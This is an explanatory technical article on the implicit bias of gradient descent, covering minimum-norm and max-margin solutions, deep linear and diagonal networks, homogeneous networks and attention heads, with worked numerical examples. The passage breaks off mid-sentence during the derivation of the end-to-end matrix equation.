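# The implicit bias of gradient descent in deep linear networks and attention layers

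## What implicit bias is and how it is studied

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss (a number measuring the mismatch between outputs and examples) and takes a small step in the opposite direction, in which the loss falls fastest. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights match the examples perfectly, and gradient descent has to end at one of them. Implicit bias, or implicit regularization, is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the loss favors them.

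Implicit bias entered deep learning as a possible explanation for why trained networks generalize, meaning that they are accurate on examples outside the training set. Neyshabur and colleagues (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, argued from experiments that something other than network size was limiting what trained networks learn. Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that standard image classifiers can fit randomly assigned labels, so their size alone does not stop them from memorizing. When they removed the techniques explicitly added to help an ImageNet classifier generalize, its accuracy on new images fell from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Much of the explanation therefore had to lie elsewhere, and the training algorithm was an obvious candidate.

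Theorists usually try to express the preference as a function $R$ of the weights. In *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) describes the goal as finding an $R$ such that training, whenever it reaches zero loss, ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest $R$. Such a function does not always exist. Vardi reports a proof that no informative $R$ describes the endpoint for a single neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Ordinary linear regression does have such a function, which an example with two weights can illustrate.

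### A problem with many exact solutions

Take one training example with input $x=(1,2)$ and target 5, and a model that outputs $w_1+2w_2$. Every point on the line $w_1+2w_2=5$ fits exactly. With the squared-error loss

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\,(w_1+2w_2-5)^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=(w_1+2w_2-5)\,(1,2),$$

the gradient is a multiple of $(1,2)$ wherever the weights happen to be. Gradient descent started at $(0,0)$ therefore never leaves the line through the origin and $(1,2)$. With step size 0.1 it visits $(0.5,1)$, $(0.75,1.5)$ and $(0.875,1.75)$, halving the remaining error each time, and converges to $(1,2)$. This is the shortest of all the solutions: its Euclidean length is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, against 2.5 for $(0,2.5)$, 3.16 for $(3,1)$ and 5 for $(5,0)$. Nothing in $L$ refers to length.

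If training starts at $(4,-2)$ instead, the model again outputs 0, so the steps are the same as before and training ends at $(5,0)$, the solution nearest to the new start. Because $(4,-2)$ is perpendicular to $(1,2)$, it has no effect on the output. The gradient therefore has no component along it, and training cannot remove it.

The argument carries over to any number of examples. Put the inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets in a vector $y$. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$ is $X^\top(Xw-y)$, a combination of the rows of $X$, so the total displacement from the start $w(0)$ is also a combination of rows. Suppose training converges to an exact solution $\hat w$. Any other exact solution has the form $\hat w+z$ with $Xz=0$, which makes $z$ perpendicular to every row. By Pythagoras,

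$$\|\hat w+z-w(0)\|^2=\|\hat w-w(0)\|^2+\|z\|^2 ,$$

and hence

$$\hat w=\arg\min_{Xw=y}\|w-w(0)\| .$$

From a zero start, this is the minimum-norm solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives this proof for the zero start and compares the result with explicit regularization. With a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ added to the loss, the minimizer tends to the same point as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. In the example, the penalized solution is $\frac{5}{5+\lambda}(1,2)$.

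The endpoint does not depend on the step size, as long as gradient descent converges. Convergence requires a step size below $2/\|X\|^2$, where $\|X\|$ is the largest factor by which $X$ stretches a vector. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) gives this condition. Here the threshold is 0.4. A step size of 0.3 overshoots to $(1.5,3)$, then moves back to $(0.75,1.5)$, and eventually converges to $(1,2)$. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) that the endpoint also stays the same when each step uses a random subset of the examples, and, from a zero start, when momentum carries part of the previous step into the next one.

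For stochastic gradient descent, which here uses one example per step, Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, obtained the result from an exact account of distances. For every exact solution $w$, after $T$ steps of size $\eta$,

$$\|w-w_0\|^2=\|w-w_T\|^2+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(2-\eta\|x_i\|^2\right)e_i^2 ,$$

where $e_i$ is the prediction error at step $i$. The sum is the same whichever solution one puts in for $w$, so a solution nearest to the start is also nearest to the current weights, and it remains so in the limit. One step of the example confirms the arithmetic. For $w=(5,0)$ the identity reads $25=21.25+3.75$, and for $w=(1,2)$ it reads $5=1.25+3.75$.

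Other methods end at different solutions. A method that used only the signs of the gradient, and changed both weights by the same gradually shrinking amount at each step, would move them from the origin along $(1,1)$ to $(5/3,5/3)$, which is also an exact fit.

Having the minimum norm does not guarantee that a solution predicts well on new data. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm solution for the MNIST handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error fell to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. This is consistent with the theorem, because the two norms belong to different representations of the images, but it is evidence against treating a small norm as a general measure of a solution's quality.

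### From steps to a flow

Much of the theory replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps, written as a differential equation in time $t$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla L(w).$$

In the example, the flow from the origin is $w(t)=(1-e^{-5t})\,(1,2)$. Gradient descent is the Euler discretization of this equation. It follows the current slope for a short time $\eta$, then recomputes the slope. After one step of size 0.1, gradient descent has covered 50% of the way to $(1,2)$, while the flow has covered 39% at time 0.1. The paths coincide here because they are straight. When the path curves, each finite step leaves it slightly, and the endpoint can change. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, note that considerably fewer works study the discrete iterations than the flow, which is easier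 to analyze using differential equations.

### Norms, singular values and rank

Which solution is smallest depends on how size is measured. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Of the two solutions $(1,2)$ and $(0,2.5)$ of $w_1+2w_2=5$, the first has the smaller Euclidean norm ($\sqrt5$ versus 2.5) and the second has the smaller $\ell_1$ norm (2.5 versus 3). The point $(0,2.5)$ has the least $\ell_1$ norm of all solutions. Its zero entry is typical, because minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm tends to give sparse solutions, which have many zero entries.

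For matrices the corresponding quantities come from singular values. A $2\times2$ matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes; larger matrices do the same with spheres and ellipsoids. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Compare

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

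$A$ has singular values 4 and 3, so its rank is 2. The second row of $B$ is twice the first, so $B$ flattens the circle to a line segment. $B$ has singular values 5 and 0, and its rank is 1.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which equals the Euclidean norm of its singular values. It is 5 for both $A$ and $B$. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which is 7 for $A$ and 5 for $B$. Because the nuclear norm is the $\ell_1$ norm of the singular values, minimizing it tends to set some of them to zero, producing a low-rank matrix.

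### Deep linear networks

An ordinary neural network alternates multiplication by weight matrices with a nonlinear function applied to each number. A deep linear network drops the nonlinear function and keeps the stack of matrices:

$$f(x)=W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x .$$

The product $W=W_L\cdots W_1$ is the end-to-end matrix. If the intermediate layers are wide enough, the network can represent exactly the same linear maps as a single matrix.

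Training, however, updates the factors. The smallest case has one weight per layer, $f(x)=uvx$, with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. The loss is zero at $(u,v)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but $\tfrac12$ at the origin, halfway between them, so it is not convex. The origin is a saddle point, because the gradient is zero there but the loss falls along $(1,1)$ and rises along $(1,-1)$. As a function of the product $p=uv$, the loss $\tfrac12(p-1)^2$ is a parabola, which is convex and has no saddle point.

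This is why the model is worth studying despite its limited expressive power. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, note that it shares a non-convex loss, more weights than necessary and nonlinear training dynamics with practical networks, but can still be analyzed exactly. Factoring the weights can also change the solution that training finds. Zhao studies a rescaled version of the two-weight problem above with each weight written as a square, $w_i=u_i^2$. Gradient flow on the $u_i$ from very small, equal, positive values then ends with $w$ close to the sparse solution $(0,2.5)$, whereas training $w$ directly gives $(1,2)$. The factoring leaves the data, the loss and the model's outputs on the solution line unchanged.

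Researchers disagree about how far such results generalize. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count deep linear networks among the solvable cases that help researchers identify which mechanisms to look for in realistic systems. *Position* (2025) goes further and calls for new studies to prioritize layered structure over nonlinear activations until its limits have been explored. By contrast, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) stresses that nonlinearities between layers let early computations combine into later, more complex ones, which a product of matrices cannot do. This objection limits what theorems about linear networks can explain, but these networks remain useful for isolating the effect of depth on training.

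### One attention head

Attention is the part of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, that moves information between tokens, the words or word pieces of a text. Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it its standard form. Each token has a vector $x_i$, and one attention head uses three trainable matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ to compute a query, a key and a value from it:

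$$q_i=Q^\top x_i,\qquad k_j=K^\top x_j,\qquad v_j=V^\top x_j .$$

The attention logit $s_{ij}$ compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$. The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1 over $j$, and the output $g_i$ is the weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}},\qquad g_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j ,$$

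where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key.

In an example with two tokens and $d_k=4$, the query is $(1,1,1,1)$ and the keys are $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,-1,0,0)$. The dot products are 2 and 0, and dividing by $\sqrt4$ gives logits 1 and 0. The attention weights are $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$ and $0.27$. If the values are $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, the output is about $(2.92,1.08)$.

If the query is five times as long, the logits become 5 and 0, and the attention weights become 0.993 and 0.007. The derivative of the first weight $\alpha$ with respect to its own logit, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, drops from about 0.20 to 0.007. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into this region, where gradients are tiny.

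Many settings of a head compute the same thing. Doubling $Q$ and halving $K$ changes no logit, because apart from the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$ the logits depend on the two matrices only through the key-query matrix $W=KQ^\top$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_j^\top W x_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

This product has the form of a two-layer linear network, so the linear theory is a starting point for analyzing attention. That theory does not include the softmax that follows the product.

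### Three meanings of "first order"

First-order methods are algorithms that use gradients but not second derivatives. They include gradient descent, momentum methods and Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each weight's step based on the recent size of its gradients.

Elsewhere, "first order" describes an approximation to the model itself, which replaces the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. This expansion is linear in the weights, though usually not in the input. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that suitably scaled networks train like their linearizations in the limit of infinite width. The approximation belongs to the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move. For example, the expansion of $uv$ around $(1,1)$ is $u+v-1$. At $(1.1,1.1)$ it gives 1.2, while the true value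 is 1.21, and at $(2,2)$ it gives 3, while the true value is 4.

From here on, "first-order regime" means the idealization in which training steps of size $\eta$ are small enough to ignore effects of order $\eta^2$, and noise, momentum and adaptive scaling are left out. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) use the phrase this way in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* when stating the limitations of their gradient analysis of a single head. To first order, a step lowers the loss by $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$. In the two-weight problem, $\|\nabla L\|^2=125$ at the origin, so a step of 0.001 should lower the loss by 0.125. The actual drop is 0.1247. For a step of 0.1, the formula predicts a drop of 12.5, which is the entire loss, but the actual drop is 9.4.

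A model can be in the first-order regime and still be far from its linearization. Gradient flow on $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ from $u=v=0.01$ satisfies the idealization exactly, yet both weights grow a hundredfold as they approach $(1,1)$. At that point the model's output is 1, but the linearization around the start gives 0.02. The regime also excludes Adam, even though Adam is a first-order method.

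## Margin maximization when the training loss has no minimum

With squared error, gradient descent approaches weights that fit the targets exactly. Classifiers usually train on a different kind of loss, which no finite weights minimize. Take a linear classifier for two classes, labeled $y=\pm1$, which predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed points $z_i=y_ix_i$, and the classifier is right on example $i$ exactly when $w^\top z_i>0$. The two standard losses are the exponential and the logistic loss,

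$$\mathcal L(w)=\sum_i e^{-w^\top z_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal L(w)=\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-w^\top z_i}\right),$$

where $\mathcal L$ denotes the loss, leaving $L$ for the number of layers.

Suppose the data are linearly separable, so that some vector $u$ has $u^\top z_i>0$ for every $i$. Along the ray $cu$, every term of the loss shrinks toward zero as $c$ grows, but none ever reaches it. There is no finite stationary point either. For the exponential loss,

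$$u^\top\nabla\mathcal L(w)=-\sum_i e^{-w^\top z_i}\,u^\top z_i<0$$

at every $w$, so the gradient never vanishes. Gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the gradient toward zero, which can happen only if every $w^\top z_i$ goes to infinity. The weights therefore grow forever. Predictions depend only on the direction $w/\|w\|$, and this can converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified the limit. The margin of a direction is the smallest value of $w^\top z_i/\|w\|$, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin. That is also the direction of the hard-margin support vector machine, a classical classifier defined by

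$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top z_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

Its margin is $1/\|\hat w\|$, so minimizing the norm under these constraints maximizes the margin.

### A two-point example

Let the signed points be $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The summed exponential loss is $e^{-w_1}+e^{-2w_2}$, and gradient flow splits into two separate equations:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=e^{-w_1},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=2e^{-2w_2}.$$

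With both weights starting at zero, the solutions are $w_1=\log(1+t)$ and $w_2=\tfrac12\log(1+4t)$. The smallest-norm vector satisfying $w_1\ge1$ and $2w_2\ge1$ is $\hat w=(1,0.5)$, so by the theorem $w_2/w_1$ tends to 0.5.

| $t$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_2/w_1$ | loss | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.7 | 0.653 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 3.00 | 0.65 | 0.012 | 0.839 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 5.30 | 0.58 | 0.000125 | 0.867 |
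| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.00000125 | 0.876 |
| limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.894 |

The ratio starts near 2, because the longer point initially has the larger gradient, and then falls very slowly. For large $t$ it is about $0.5+0.69/\log t$. It reaches 0.51 only at $t\approx10^{30}$, when the loss is about $10^{-30}$.

### Why the closest points decide

Soudry and colleagues explain the limit by looking at the gradient late in training. Assume that the direction converges to some $w_\infty$, and write $w(t)=g(t)\,w_\infty+\rho(t)$, where $g(t)$ goes to infinity and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows more slowly. For the exponential loss,

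$$-\nabla\mathcal L(w)=\sum_i e^{-g(t)\,w_\infty^\top z_i}\;e^{-\rho(t)^\top z_i}\;z_i .$$

As $g(t)$ grows, the terms with the smallest $w_\infty^\top z_i$ dwarf all others. They belong to the points closest to the decision boundary, the support vectors. Late updates are thus positive combinations of support vectors, and because the weights grow without limit, these updates eventually outweigh the start and everything learned early on. Rescaled so that its smallest $w^\top z_i$ is 1, the limit satisfies

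$$\hat w=\sum_i\alpha_i z_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\qquad \alpha_i=0\ \text{ unless }\ \hat w^\top z_i=1 .$$

These conditions are enough to identify the maximum-margin solution. If $w$ is any other vector that meets the constraints, then

$$w^\top\hat w=\sum_i\alpha_i\,w^\top z_i\ \ge\ \sum_i\alpha_i=\|\hat w\|^2,$$

and $w$ cannot be shorter than $\hat w$.

The argument also gives the growth rate. If $w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$, each support vector contributes $e^{-\rho^\top z_i}z_i/t$ to the update, while $\hat w\log t$ has derivative $\hat w/t$. The two agree when $e^{-\rho^\top z_i}=\alpha_i$. In the example, the ratio of the exponential factors $1/(1+t)$ and $1/(1+4t)$ approaches 4 to 1, which is also the ratio of the coefficients in $\hat w=1\cdot(1,0)+\tfrac14\cdot(0,2)$. Adding a third signed point at $(3,3)$ would not change the limit, because along $\hat w\log t$ its loss term falls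 like $t^{-4.5}$, while the other two fall like $t^{-1}$.

The full proof does not assume that the direction of the weights converges. It holds for every separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed step size. With squared error, the result does depend on the starting point, because the component of the initial weights that does not affect the outputs remains in the final weights.

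### Slow convergence and its consequences

For almost every dataset, $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. The norm then grows like $\log t$, the loss falls like $1/t$, and the distance between the current direction and its limit shrinks like $1/\log t$. In degenerate datasets, where some support vector has coefficient $\alpha_i=0$, the bound on that distance weakens to $\log\log t/\log t$.

Validation loss can rise even while the validation error falls, because the loss on any example that the maximum-margin classifier gets wrong grows with the norm of the weights, like $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of that improvement came early, since the error was already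 9.1% at epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training images. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the predicted rise in validation loss than for a benefit from late margin growth. Good accuracy may not require such long training. Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that a linear classifier can reach a large margin on most of the training data, enough to generalize well, long before its direction converges.

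The theorem requires a loss with an exponential tail. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which losses with polynomial tails did not lead to the maximum margin, because the nearest points no longer dominate the gradient. In the two-point example, if the loss is $1/w_1+1/(2w_2)$ for positive weights, gradient flow gives $w_1\approx(3t)^{1/3}$ and $w_2\approx(1.5t)^{1/3}$, so $w_2/w_1$ tends to 0.79 instead of 0.5.

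The same growth law holds for the cross-entropy loss with more than two classes, where each class has its own weight vector. The constraints then require the correct class's score to exceed every other class's score by at least 1. Theorems about attention use similar constraints between tokens.

### Deep linear classifiers

A deep linear network with a single output computes $W_L\cdots W_1x$, which is again a linear classifier. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that gradient flow drives its loss to zero on separable data, provided that the start is not a stationary point and has a loss no higher than that of the zero classifier. Every layer grows without bound, and each normalized layer approaches a rank-one matrix:

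$$\frac{W_k}{\|W_k\|_F}\approx u_kv_k^\top .$$

A rank-one weight matrix takes the input's component along the unit vector $v_k$ and outputs a multiple of the unit vector $u_k$. Neighboring layers also align, meaning that $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ end up on the same line. As a result, none of a layer's norm goes toward outputs that the next layer discards.

The proof uses the fact that gradient flow keeps $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}-W_kW_k^\top$ constant for every pair of neighboring layers. Because the network has one output, $W_L$ is a single row and $W_L^\top W_L$ has rank one. So $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$ is a rank-one matrix plus a fixed matrix, and the fixed part becomes negligible as the weights grow. $W_{L-1}$ therefore approaches rank one, with its output direction along $W_L$. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer, down to the first.

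For the exponential and logistic losses, the product of the layers converges to the maximum-margin direction, just as a single layer does. Ji and Telgarsky first proved this for almost all datasets whose support vectors span the input space. They later removed both restrictions in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020), assuming that training has reached a point where the network classifies every example correctly.

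### When depth changes the penalty

How a network's layers are connected can change which classifier gradient descent prefers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee et al., 2018) compares architectures by the smallest squared norm of all the weights with which the network can compute $x\mapsto\beta^\top x$. For a fully connected network of $L$ layers, this minimum is $L\|\beta\|^{2/L}$. It increases with $\|\beta\|$, so minimizing it under the margin constraints selects the same classifier at any depth.

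In a diagonal linear network, each coordinate of the classifier $\beta$ is a product of weights, one from each layer. With two layers, $\beta_i=a_ib_i$. Since $a_i^2+b_i^2\ge2|a_ib_i|$, the minimum sum of squared weights that produces a given $\beta$ is $2\sum_i|\beta_i|$, twice its $\ell_1$ norm. With $L$ layers the minimum is $L\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/L}$, which favors sparse classifiers more strongly as depth increases.

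A convolutional layer slides a filter across its input. Gunasekar and colleagues used filters as long as the input, wrapping around at the ends. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a vector as a sum of waves, turns this operation into multiplication of separate coordinates. A linear convolutional network is therefore a diagonal network in the frequency domain, and its penalty is

$$L\sum_i|\hat\beta_i|^{2/L},$$

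where $\hat\beta$ holds the Fourier coefficients of $\beta$.

All three networks can represent every linear classifier, but their penalties lead to different solutions even with two layers and the single signed point $(1,2)$. Under the constraint $\beta_1+2\beta_2\ge1$, the fully connected penalty is smallest at $(0.2,0.4)$, the diagonal one at $(0,0.5)$ and the convolutional one at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The Fourier coefficients of a vector with two entries are $(\beta_1+\beta_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(\beta_1-\beta_2)/\sqrt2$, so the convolutional solution has only one nonzero coefficient.

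The convolutional theorem requires stronger assumptions than the fully connected one. Gunasekar and colleagues assumed that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and gradients converge in direction, and that the Fourier coefficients satisfy a technical condition. With two layers, the limit then minimizes the penalty. With three or more, the penalty is not convex, and they proved only that the limit is a stationary point. Practical filters are usually much shorter than the input, which can change the bias. The fully connected result holds only for networks with one output. With several outputs, gradient descent favors a small nuclear norm even when there are just two fully connected layers.

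### Homogeneous networks

Many nonlinear networks share the property behind these results. A network $\Phi(\theta;x)$ with weights $\theta$ is homogeneous of order $L$ if

$$\Phi(c\,\theta;x)=c^L\,\Phi(\theta;x)\qquad\text{for all } c>0 .$$

Deep linear networks are homogeneous of degree $L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Networks with the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, are also homogeneous if they have no added constants (biases) and no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A softmax attention head with trainable queries and keys is not homogeneous, because scaling up its logits pushes the attention weights toward 0 or 1 instead of multiplying the output by a fixed power of the scaling factor.

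Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended margin maximization to this class. Write $q_i(\theta)=y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)$, which is positive when example $i$ is correctly classified. The normalized margin is $\min_iq_i(\theta)/\|\theta\|^L$, and a smoothed version of it is

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

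Once the summed exponential loss drops below 1, the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases under gradient flow, the loss goes to zero and the weights go to infinity. As the weights grow, the gap between the two versions of the margin goes to zero. In the two-point example, the loss reaches 1 at $t=0.5$, and $\tilde\gamma$ rises from 0.798 at $t=100$ to 0.862 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

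The proof that $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases is short. Let $r=\|\theta\|$. Differentiating the definition of homogeneity at $c=1$ gives $\theta^\top\nabla q_i=Lq_i$. Every $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, because no single loss term exceeds the total. Along gradient flow,

$$r\,\frac{dr}{dt}=L\sum_ie^{-q_i}q_i\ \ge\ L\,\mathcal L\log\frac1{\mathcal L}.$$

The loss falls at the rate $\|d\theta/dt\|^2$, which is at least $(dr/dt)^2$. Dividing by $r\,dr/dt$ and applying the bound above gives

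$$\frac{d}{dt}\log r\ \le\ \frac1L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L},$$

which rearranges to $\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\ge0$. If the direction of the weights is changing, the inequality is strict.

Lyu and Li also showed that the parameter norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$ and the loss falls like $1/\big(t(\log t)^{2-2/L}\big)$, which for $L=1$ are the rates for linear models. Their proof for gradient descent with finite steps requires networks smoother than ReLU networks. They also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs. The normalized margin reached only about 0.00018 with a constant step size, but about 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss fell.

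### Why a KKT point can fall short

An increasing margin need not reach the largest possible value. Lyu and Li proved that any limiting direction of the weights is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i(\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

At a KKT point, $\theta$ satisfies the constraints and equals $\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla q_i(\theta)$, with $\lambda_i\ge0$ and $\lambda_i=0$ wherever $q_i>1$. For a linear classifier, these are the conditions on $\hat w$ given above, and they guarantee a global optimum. The proof of that guarantee requires the constraints to be linear in the weights. In a deep network the constraints are nonlinear, and a KKT point, like a point of zero gradient, may be a saddle point.

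Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, found cases where gradient flow converges to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum. One is a two-layer diagonal network with $\beta_i=a_ib_i$, trained on the single signed point $(1,2)$ from the start $a=b=(1,0)$. The gradient for $a_2$ is proportional to $b_2$ and vice versa, so both stay at zero and the classifier keeps the direction $(1,0)$. In this direction, the weights need a squared norm of 2 to meet the margin constraint, whereas the sparse classifier $(0,0.5)$ needs only 1. The weights $a=b=(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon},\sqrt{\varepsilon/2})$ also meet the constraint and have squared norm $2-\varepsilon$, so better solutions exist arbitrarily close to the KKT point.

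This start is exceptional, but gradient flow from nearby starts behaves similarly for a very long time. If both second weights begin at 0.01 instead of 0, gradient flow keeps $a_2=0.01\,a_1^2$. The second coordinate reaches the first only when $a_1=a_2=100$, where the output is 30,000 and the loss is $e^{-30000}$. The asymptotic theorem is correct here, but it does not describe any training run that a computer could complete.

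Their ReLU example has two neurons and the inputs $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both labeled $+1$. With positive probability, a standard random initialization makes one neuron active on both inputs and the other on neither. The inactive neuron never trains, and the limit has a squared norm of 8 when scaled to meet the constraints. Using one neuron for each input would require only about 3.9. This gap becomes arbitrarily large as the angle between the inputs approaches 180 degrees.

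Vardi and colleagues proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum of the margin maximization problem. Two-layer diagonal networks also reach it if no hidden neuron's weights vanish in the limit. Diagonal networks with three or more layers can fail to reach it even without vanishing weights.

Lyu and Li's result also did not guarantee that the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. In 2020, Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge for networks built from standard components such as linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, by showing that its path has finite length.

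More recent work covers other optimizers and non-homogeneous networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) obtains KKT results for both optimizers, with margins measured in other norms. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of gradient descent to networks with skip connections and a wider range of activations. It requires the deviation from homogeneity to grow more slowly than the output, and training to reach a loss that is small relative to that deviation. The margin then increases almost monotonically, and the direction converges to a KKT point of a problem that keeps only the highest-order part of the network. For $f(x)=v(1+u)x$, where the 1 represents a skip connection, that part is $uvx$.

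## How stacking linear layers changes gradient descent

Stacking linear layers adds no expressive power, but it makes gradient descent move the end-to-end matrix along a different path. For gradient flow from suitable starting weights, one equation describes this path at any depth. The derivation starts from the conserved quantity that Ji and Telgarsky used to prove that the layers of a linear classifier align.

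### The conservation law

Write the loss as a function $\ell(W)$ of the end-to-end matrix, and let $G=\nabla\ell(W)$. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes layer $j$ according to

$$\frac{dW_j}{dt}=-(W_L\cdots W_{j+1})^\top\,G\,(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiplying this equation on the right by $W_j^\top$, and the one for layer $j+1$ on the left by $W_{j+1}^\top$, produces the same expression twice:

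$$W_{j+1}^\top\frac{dW_{j+1}}{dt}=-(W_L\cdots W_{j+1})^\top\,G\,(W_j\cdots W_1)^\top=\frac{dW_j}{dt}W_j^\top .$$

Adding each side to its own transpose turns both into derivatives of products:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}\right)=\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_jW_j^\top\right).$$

Under gradient flow, the difference $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}-W_jW_j^\top$ stays constant for any data and any differentiable loss. In gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step can change it by an amount of order $\eta^2$.

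For the two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$, the law implies that $u^2-v^2$ never changes. With the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, gradient flow from $(2,0)$ follows the hyperbola $u^2-v^2=4$ to $(2.06,0.49)$. From $(0.01,0.01)$ it follows the diagonal to $(1,1)$. Both endpoints compute the same function, but the starting weights determine how the two layers split the product.

### The equation for the end-to-end matrix

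Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived the equation for a balanced initialization, in which the conserved difference is zero:

$$W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top .$$

Layers that all start at the same multiple of the identity satisfy this exactly. Very small random layers satisfy it approximately, because both sides are close to zero.

A singular value decomposition $W_j=U_j\Sigma_jV_j^\top$ splits a layer into input directions (the columns of $V_j$), stretching factors (the singular values in $\Sigma_j$) and output directions (the columns of $U_j$). In a balanced network, neighboring layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of one layer are the input directions of the next, up to rotations among directions that share a singular value. Multiplying the layers therefore multiplies their singular values, so a singular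 value $\sigma$ of $W$ comes from a singular value $\sigma^{1/L}$ in every layer.

The product rule gives $dW/dt$ as a sum with one term per layer. In each term, $G$ stands between the product of the later layers times its own transpose and the corresponding product for the earlier layers. Balance turns both products into powers of $W$:

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(WW^\top\right)^{\frac{L-j}{L}}G\left(W^\top W\right)^{\frac{j-1}{L}} .$$

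With $L=1$ this is ordinary gradient flow. The widths of the hidden layers do not appear in it.

The equation is easiest to read in terms of the singular vectors of $W$. With two layers, it multiplies the component of $G$ along output direction $r$ and input direction $q$ by $\sigma_r+\sigma_q$. If $W$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.1, and every entry of $G$ is 1, then

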